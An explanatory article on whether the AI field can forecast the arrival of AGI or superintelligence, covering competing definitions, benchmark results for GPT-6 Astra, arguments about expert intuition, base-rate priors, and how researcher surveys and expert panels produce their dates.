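# Can the AI field predict how close AGI or superintelligence is?

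## What is being predicted, and what would count as predicting it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People use both terms loosely and often mean different things by them. Researchers, executives and professional forecasters have still predicted dates for both, and people in the field call these forecasts timelines.

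At the end of 2026, published timelines differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, roughly the year by which the typical panelist saw an even chance of it. Some people in the industry think AGI has already arrived. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that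 AGI had arrived.

Forecasts differ partly because people disagree about how fast AI is improving, and partly because they use the same name for different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organization RAND, concludes that definitions explain some of the spread but by no means all, because people with similar training, in the same organizations, looking at the same data, still reach very different dates.

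### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

The broadest definitions cover every task. Large surveys of AI researchers ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask about the full automation of labor, the point at which every occupation could run without people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. Yet in the 2023 survey, the median forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, 69 years apart. 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found the gap hard to explain. Respondents may have pictured a world that keeps a few human jobs, such as priests, by choice, or they may not have thought the questions through. The meaning of HLMI also varies. An older survey used it for machines that can carry out most professions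 as well as a typical person, a much lower standard, and Sarma and colleagues use both meanings in a single report.

OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn, and much of that work is physical.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panelists a more specific definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor.

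A named test is narrower still. Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of hundreds of forecasters, ties its AGI question to four conditions that outsiders can check, one of which involves robots handling objects. 80,000 Hours objects that the test may be too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and also too lenient, because a model could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help much with science.

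Superintelligence lies further up the same scale, and the border between it and AGI is unclear. The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In charts of its past forecasts, the project labels that milestone AGI, though it is well above the level OpenAI's charter describes. In the United States, the term "superintelligence" also has an official use that covers all AI systems, whatever their ability. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence", but leaves the legal meaning unchanged for now.

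Whether AGI has already arrived can depend on the definition chosen. If AGI means AI that can work out unfamiliar games as efficiently as people can, it arrived in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of this kind, ran Astra on its newest one, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the model could keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Under the standard conditions, where it could carry forward only written notes, it scored 62.7%.

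The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to beat a top-tenth professional at nine-tenths of the work in every desk occupation, and the panel's median forecast for that was 2050. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives Astra's results on two tests closer to office life: 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers workflows of many steps. These scores don't convert neatly into shares of a job, but they are hard to reconcile with meeting that definition. The panel members answered about four months before Astra came out and may have changed their forecasts since. Still, Astra can count as AGI today under one definition while AGI remains a couple of decades away under another.

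ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and says it does not claim that Astra qualifies. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, also called the result impressive but not proof of AGI.

The executives' statements about AGI are weak evidence of what Astra can do because, as reported, none came with a threshold that Astra had crossed and earlier models had not. Brockman offered a personal belief, and OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim. When a reporter asked whether the company was declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined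 term". Huang had already announced AGI in March, before Astra existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. He also sells the chips, and his September post promoted the 400,000 Nvidia processors still to come online. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* notes that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless.

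### Capability, deployment and effect

Even people who share a definition can be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

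No one knows how long the gaps will last. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable AI might even help with its own rollout. Astra's release shows the gap on a small scale. OpenAI delayed the model for extra safety testing, offered it first to a limited set of organizations, and restricted its strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

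The 2027 and 2050 forecasts also differ on whether the AI must be publicly available. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A company reaches that milestone roughly when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI, and it could do so without anyone outside knowing. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to be on sale at a tolerable price, so an unreleased model would not count, however capable it was.

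### What a usable forecast contains

A checkable forecast needs an event defined precisely enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it had happened. It also needs a probability for each date and a rule for scoring the result.

The forecast "AGI in 2027" has none of this. Suppose that in December 2027 a model does most office work well, fails at projects that last months, and costs ten times as much as the staff it would replace. A forecaster who had OpenAI's charter in mind would say the forecast was right, a critic who prefers the panel's definition would say it was wrong, and no further fact about the model could settle the disagreement. The forecast also omits how sure the forecaster was.

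*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, and many people took its title for a firm date. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

The most likely year for a milestone can be earlier than the median, which is the year by which the total probability reaches 50%. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years and "never", the most likely year is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median is 2030, because the probabilities add up to 45% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030.

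Some forecasts also depend on conditions. The panel's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI comes before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 was nearer 40% than 50%. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The group conceded in August 2026 that it had not been clear about this. It had implied in its documents that its dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. If governments forced a pause in 2027, the forecast would count as neither right nor wrong.

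Someone also has to decide whether the forecast came true. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's question, AGI exists once more than half the panelists agree that it does. This works better for a broad definition than a fixed checklist would, but it makes the panel the judge of its own forecast.

Once it is settled whether the event happened, the forecast can be scored. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the milestone does not arrive in 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.04 and one who gave it 70% scores 0.49. If it does arrive, they score 0.64 and 0.09 respectively.

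One such score is weak evidence of skill, since a 20% event happens one time in five. Judging skill takes many forecasts. Part of skill is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives fifty separate events a 20% chance each, about ten of them happen. If twenty-five happen, the stated probabilities were much too low.

AGI can arrive for the first time only once, if it arrives at all, so nobody can build a track record of predicting it. Forecasters can build one on nearer questions, such as how well next year's models will do on a given test, and then argue that the skill carries over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on an event without precedent.

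### Benchmarks and the companies that compete on them

Much of the case that AGI is near rests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The scoring rule can make a steady gain in efficiency look like a leap. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of 135 small games without instructions, all of which people have solved with no preparation. For each level, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scorers divide the number of moves a good first-time human player needed by the number the model needed, and square the result. If the person took 10 moves, a model that takes 100 gets 1%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 10 gets full marks. Halving the number of moves from 20 to 10 therefore quadruples the score.

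The scores did rise sharply. In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1%. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in the summer, up from 0.43% for its predecessor three months earlier. In September Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions. The feeling that AGI is close, which this rise might well produce, would rest on one set of closed games with fixed rules. ARC Prize itself says these games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

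Frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, have strong commercial reasons to produce such moments. They sell access to their models and raise enormous sums on the promise of better ones, and a record score is easy to show customers and investors. Sarma and colleagues recount that four of these companies released major models between November 17 and December 11, 2025, and that each briefly claimed top benchmark positions before the next overtook it. In the week of Astra's launch, Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates of their own.

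The race between AI companies may distort people's sense of how close AGI or superintelligence is. A company can pull ahead of its rivals every month without anyone learning how much progress remains, and executives who need to raise capital benefit from saying that the goal is near. But these executives also see the next generation of models before anyone else does, and 80,000 Hours counts them among the people who have been most right about recent progress, though too optimistic.

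The evidence on whether anyone can forecast AGI includes arguments about expertise, surveys, the record of past predictions, benchmark trends, and measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research. The effects of competition are relevant to all of these. Older forecasting fields, from weather to earthquakes, offer a comparison, and only some of them have long records of scored forecasts.

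## Arguments that AI researchers are poorly placed to judge

People at frontier companies know how their models work and see new ones before anyone else. According to several arguments, most of them older than today's AI, this knowledge does little to help them predict when AGI will arrive.

### Conditions for expert intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgment, and his fellow psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions serve them well. They set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that skilled intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory, so it can develop only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had the chance to learn those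 cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The early signs exist, the nurses see many infants, and they soon learn whether they were right. Stock traders have no such cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

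An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Expertise in one task may not extend to another. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared professions and found skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and other parts badly. Kahneman and Klein think this mixture is typical. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will prosper but not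 whether its shares are underpriced.

One argument against relying on AI researchers' predictions is that reliable intuition requires regular cues and practice with feedback. AGI has never been reached, so nobody has learned which signs come shortly before it or seen a prediction of its date come true. On this argument, researchers' intuitions about the date are unreliable, however much they know about building models. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) assessed predictions of AI dates against a checklist of ten features that help or hinder expert judgment. The only feature they found clearly helpful was that people expect some predictions of this kind to be wrong.

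The conditions look much better for the things AI researchers predict in their daily work:

| Condition | The date of AGI | Next year's models |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable cues | Nobody knows which signs come shortly before AGI | Spending and computing power follow fairly steady trends |
| Repeated practice | AGI can arrive for the first time only once | Companies release new models several times a year |
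| Quick, clear feedback | None before AGI arrives, and perhaps a dispute even then | Test results within months |
| A problem that splits into parts | Only if someone can list what is missing | Chips, data, money and training methods |

The best reply to this argument is that a researcher who plans a training run has to estimate its cost and the model's performance, and soon learns whether those estimates were right. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of trends in computing power and investment as high, the continued link between computing power and performance as medium, and specific dates for AGI as low.

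Whether skill at short-term prediction carries over to AGI depends on what is still missing. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between progress by grind, meaning a lot of work and money, and progress by insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, but the announced dates are seldom absurd. Insight is much harder to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mathematicians, they noted, rarely try to predict when someone will solve a problem like that. (The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.)

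Researchers who are good at predicting next year's models have a real advantage in predicting AGI if more computing power and steady refinement of current methods are enough to reach it, but may have almost none if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Researchers disagree about which is true, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that forecasters who use the growth of computing power to predict when AI will arrive often skip the question.

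Another reply is that forecasters can build models instead of relying on intuition. In a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered models superior to expert judgment. Research in other fields supports this view. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

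But Kahneman and Klein add that such a formula requires a body of similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome. There are no past cases of AGI. A model of AGI's arrival does make its author's assumptions visible, so others can challenge them, but the author still has to choose many of the important numbers by judgment.

People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, and publishers are more likely to print an exciting forecast than a dull one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, thinks both effects push published dates too early. It still guesses that AI predictions, though less reliable than many other kinds, may be fairly informative. That seems about right. The research on expertise is a good reason to discount a researcher's hunch about the date of AGI, but a weaker reason to ignore their expectations for the next generation of models.

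### Knowing how and knowing when

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people tend to estimate how far off a technology is by how hard the problem seems to them. He says the problem keeps seeming hard until very shortly before someone solves it. An expert may therefore see no way to solve it two years beforehand, just as they would have fifty years beforehand, so their not seeing a solution is little help in predicting the date.

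*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) supports this with historical cases. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful energy from splitting atoms as "moonshine". Physicists at the time had to split atoms by bombarding them with particles, and Yudkowsky suspects that this slow work influenced Rutherford's view of what was possible. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one in 1942.

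Fermi knew in the last few months before he built the first nuclear reactor that it was coming. Yudkowsky concludes that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the leading project knows, while everyone else is judging from average knowledge. On this view, people at the frontier companies have an advantage over outsiders, but only in the last year or two before the event.

He also describes a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve using common sense. The best systems then scored between 50% and 60%.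 Within months a new result reached about 70%, still below the forecast's 80% threshold but much closer to it. Yudkowsky argues that people who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to rule out much smaller achievements for two years.

Yudkowsky chose his three historical cases because the experts were wrong, and in all of them the experts thought the technology was further away than it was. Someone who said in 1853 that powered flight was fifty years away would have been exactly right, but people rarely quote correct predictions like that. Yudkowsky grants that many people said "decades" when the answer was decades. His cases show that eminent experts can fail to foresee a technology that is close, but not how often this happens. To measure that, a historian would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out and a record of what experts said about each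 one at regular intervals, which the essay does not provide.

Fermi's forecast may not have been a mistake, since being 90% confident that something is impossible still leaves up to a 10% chance that it will happen.

An expert's statement that a technology is "decades away" may still be weak evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose experts say this 95% of the time when a technology really is decades away, and 60% of the time when it is less than five years away. Someone who began with a 20% chance that the technology was close should lower that to about 14% after hearing the statement. It would be no evidence only if experts said it equally often in both situations, and Yudkowsky's cases can't establish that they do.

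In 2017 the argument applied mainly to people who said AGI was far off. Many insiders now say it is near, and the same doubt applies to them if researchers tend to feel close to the goal whenever progress is fast. Yudkowsky thought most claims in either direction weren't based on any model of progress. That criticism is somewhat weaker now that several groups have published detailed models, but it still applies to executives who offer only a feeling.

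### Popper on predicting future knowledge

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, gave a more general argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. His target was the belief that history follows laws from which a thinker can foretell its next stages. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the book, Popper thought his earlier arguments had shown only that this was a poor method, and that the new one refuted it. It begins with these steps:

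1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

From there Popper concludes that a theory of history comparable to theoretical physics is impossible, and that the search for one is a mistake.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Popper defends by saying that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. Applied to AI, the argument is that if AGI depends on discoveries nobody has made, nobody can work out when it will come.

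The argument rules out predicting what a discovery will contain, but it is still logically possible to estimate the odds that the discovery will come by a given date. Before November 2026, a mathematician could have given odds on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2030 without knowing any of the proof, though those odds might have been poor.

Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. Many AI forecasts have that form, such as the claim that next year's models will reach a given score if companies keep increasing the computing power they use at the current rate and performance keeps rising with it as it has so far.

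Forecasters who think AGI needs new ideas cannot estimate its date by examining those ideas, since nobody has them yet. They need some other basis for their odds, such as how often comparable ideas have appeared in the past, but people can disagree about which ideas are comparable.

### The missing theory of intelligence

Some critics say the question of how close AGI is has no clear meaning. Judging how far away a goal is requires either a list of what is missing or a scale for measuring what remains. Either would require an accepted theory of what intelligence consists of, and nobody has one.

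Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that the field has long made overconfident predictions, partly because no one understands intelligence well. She also disputes the assumption that success at a narrow task is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence.

AI's uneven abilities make the problem worse. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. GPT-6 Astra is hard to place on a single scale because it is so much better at unfamiliar games than at office workflows. Sarma and colleagues also consider whether the field resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers have not agreed on what counts as evidence. If it does,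 more data might not settle their disputes.

The reply is that most forecasters define AGI by what a system can do. People can check whether a machine does nearly all desk work as well as professionals do, even if they have no theory of how it works. Engineers have also predicted some things well without such a theory. They found by experiment that a language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as they add computing power and data, and they used this pattern to plan larger models.

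That reply works for recognizing AGI once it exists and for predicting some measurable quantities before then, but it doesn't show how to use those quantities to estimate how far away AGI is. The objection also applies to people who are sure that AGI is far off. Yudkowsky observes that to know AGI is decades away, someone would have to know what is missing and how hard it is to find.

### What remains without expert judgment

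Even if researchers' opinions about the date had no value as evidence, a forecaster could still use the fact that people have long been trying to build AGI and, under any demanding definition, have not yet succeeded. Tom Davidson developed this approach in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. A prior is the probability a person starts from before looking at detailed evidence. Davidson's are semi-informative because they use a few basic facts, such as when the effort began, and ignore how AI research is going.

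The simplest version uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Each year counts as one attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is assumed to be equally likely at the start. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of at least one success in the next *k* attempts is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

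AI became a field of its own at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years without AGI give a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, that it arrives in the next year, and a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, that it arrives within the next ten.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date:

| Start of the effort | Years without AGI | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence | 76 | 1.3% | 11% |
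| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2012, neural networks' breakthrough in recognizing images | 14 | 6% | 40% |
| 2017, the transformer, the design behind most language models | 9 | 9% | 50% |

One argument for a late start date is that researchers in 1956 had so little computing power that their failures may be almost no evidence about the chances of researchers today. But picking 2012 or 2017 relies on a view about which developments in AI mattered, and the method was supposed to avoid that kind of expert judgment.

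Laplace's rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, before there have been any failures, which is far too high for a project as hard as AGI. Davidson therefore chose a lower chance for the first year, favoring around 1 in 300. If 1956 counts as the first year, the chance of AGI is now about 0.3% for the next year and 2.6% for the next ten.

He also tried counting attempts by the amount of research or computing power instead of by years, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. This can raise the odds a great deal. If the next ten years bring as much research as all the years before them, the chance of success under Laplace's rule is about 50%.

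A prior of this kind leaves out changes in the tools researchers have, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. In 2012 the hypothesis had been unproved for 153 years, and Armstrong and Sotala took its age as a hint that a solution probably wasn't imminent. Laplace's rule would have put the chance of a proof by 2026 at 14/168, or about 8%. An event with an 8% chance isn't very surprising, so the rule was not clearly wrong. But it treated every year alike, even though years in which mathematicians could use powerful AI were different from those before.

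Elapsed time is most useful as a baseline for measuring how much a forecaster claims to know. Counting from 1956, Laplace's rule gives AGI about a 25% chance of arriving by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the unconditional chance near 40%, so the panel's knowledge of AI raised the chance moderately. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the next year alone is making a much stronger claim. Laplace's rule puts that chance at 1.4%, and the evidence has to multiply the odds by about seventy to raise it to 50%.

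### No resolved forecasts to learn from

In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues list several weaknesses of the field, including the lack of forecasts whose outcome is known. Most older predictions were informal and had vague targets. The models that now shape opinion come from a few people, and some of the inputs, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, are uncertain by orders of magnitude. No independent researchers have systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Weather forecasting, by contrast, has had competing research groups and decades of correction.

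The review itself shows how little checking goes on. It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions of AI dates look the same as non-experts'. Ten years earlier, Grace had reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors checked the citations.

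Even a forecast that came true might be hard to learn from. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Forecasts of AGI could also help bring about what they predict, though less directly. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. If AGI then arrived early, the optimists would seem to have judged better than they had.

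AI researchers understand the technology but have rarely had their forecasts scored. Superforecasters have top records in scored forecasting tournaments, but most are not experts in AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

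## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels

A single researcher's guess about AGI can be far off for personal reasons, such as their subfield or a lack of practice with probabilities. When thousands of researchers answer the same question, these individual errors partly cancel out, but errors they all share remain. AI Impacts has run the longest-running series of large researcher surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

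### How AI Impacts arrives at a date

AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Its first two surveys covered only two venues. The group tries to avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. It pays participants, and its 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risks.

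AI Impacts asks respondents to estimate when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. It tells them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as eligibility for jury service, and to assume that science continues without major disruption (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, on the 2023 survey).

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to become that likely. In 2023 their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The other half see three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and estimate the probability of HLMI by each.

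The analysts then fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gives them a probability for every year. They average everyone's curves year by year and publish the year when the average reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5%, 50% and 95%. The average is 50%, so the published date would be 2047, although only one of the three put the chance at 50%.

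| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| Fall 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts revised the 2022 figure to 2060 after improving its code and data cleaning. It published the most recent survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

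The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved more than a decade earlier in the year after ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts also surveyed a wider pool of researchers that year, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to the answers.

A single date also leaves out the chance of an earlier arrival. The 2023 average forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

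### The 56 years between tasks and occupations

In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2098, 56 years later than their equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap has shrunk from 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 in the 2023 survey, but it is still far too large for two milestones that should nearly coincide.

AI Impacts asks separate, randomly chosen groups of researchers when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. The two groups' answers were about 70 years apart, although both were random samples of the same profession. Because different people answered each question, the gap doesn't show that any respondent contradicted themselves.

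Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that some respondents may have imagined physical work when reading about occupations but not tasks, or may have estimated when the machines would be adopted instead of when they would be feasible, despite the instructions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Respondents asked about full automation first date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may lead them to give later dates.

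Both questions include an instruction to ignore the advantage of being human in jobs that society reserves for humans, so respondents probably weren't picturing a few such jobs.

Taken literally, the two dates imply that AI will do everything better than people, including AI research, yet some occupations will remain impossible to automate for generations. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect this. He suspects that they are choosing not to think about it very hard.

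The 2023 answers contain a smaller contradiction of the same kind. Researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. But they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 24 years, even though it would have to be able to solve those problems and do everything else.

Most respondents probably have no settled date in mind before the survey. They work one out as they respond, and the wording of the question affects their answer.

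### Asking for years or for probabilities

Whether a survey asks for years or probabilities matters almost as much. In 2023, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away on average, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. In the raw answers, the median was 20 years when respondents were asked when the chance would reach 50%, but only 30% when they were asked for the chance within 20 years.

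Nobody knows which question format gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight. Its published date of 2047 combines a date of about 2040 from one format with a date of about 2057 from the other.

The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He treated HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers. He also took the median probability for each year instead of the average, and used more flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's points.

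| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, average of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, middle respondent | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method puts full automation at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 comes from averaging the probabilities of respondents who sharply disagree. For dates late this century, many think full automation is almost certain and many others think it has almost no chance. A large enough group of doubters keeps the average below 80% for centuries, however sure everyone else is. The median probability rises much faster once more than half the respondents are confident.

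Averaging the years people name would be even worse. When respondents estimated how long it would be until full automation was 50% likely, their average answer was about 784,000 years because a few entered enormous numbers, while the median was 70 years.

The new curves changed little, and using the middle respondent barely moves the 50% date of either question taken alone. The shift from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from pooling the two questions. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that using the middle respondent is better than using the average. His caution seems right, because if one wording gives 2047 and another gives 2116, falling between them doesn't make a date more likely to be correct.

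His evidence that individuals differ widely is more useful. Even the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048.

People who see only a quoted result learn little of this. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the much later date for full automation.

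### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute instead picks its experts and questions them every month, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 of these experts, chosen as the sort of people policymakers would consult. They include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier companies. The 339 experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained many of their answers in writing.

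About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament on world politics run by a US intelligence research agency.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. Its definition requires AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all desk work. The standard is how those professionals performed in 2025, so it does not rise as AI makes workers better at their jobs.

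The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All these figures assume that AGI comes before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' estimates are about 20% by 2039, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065.

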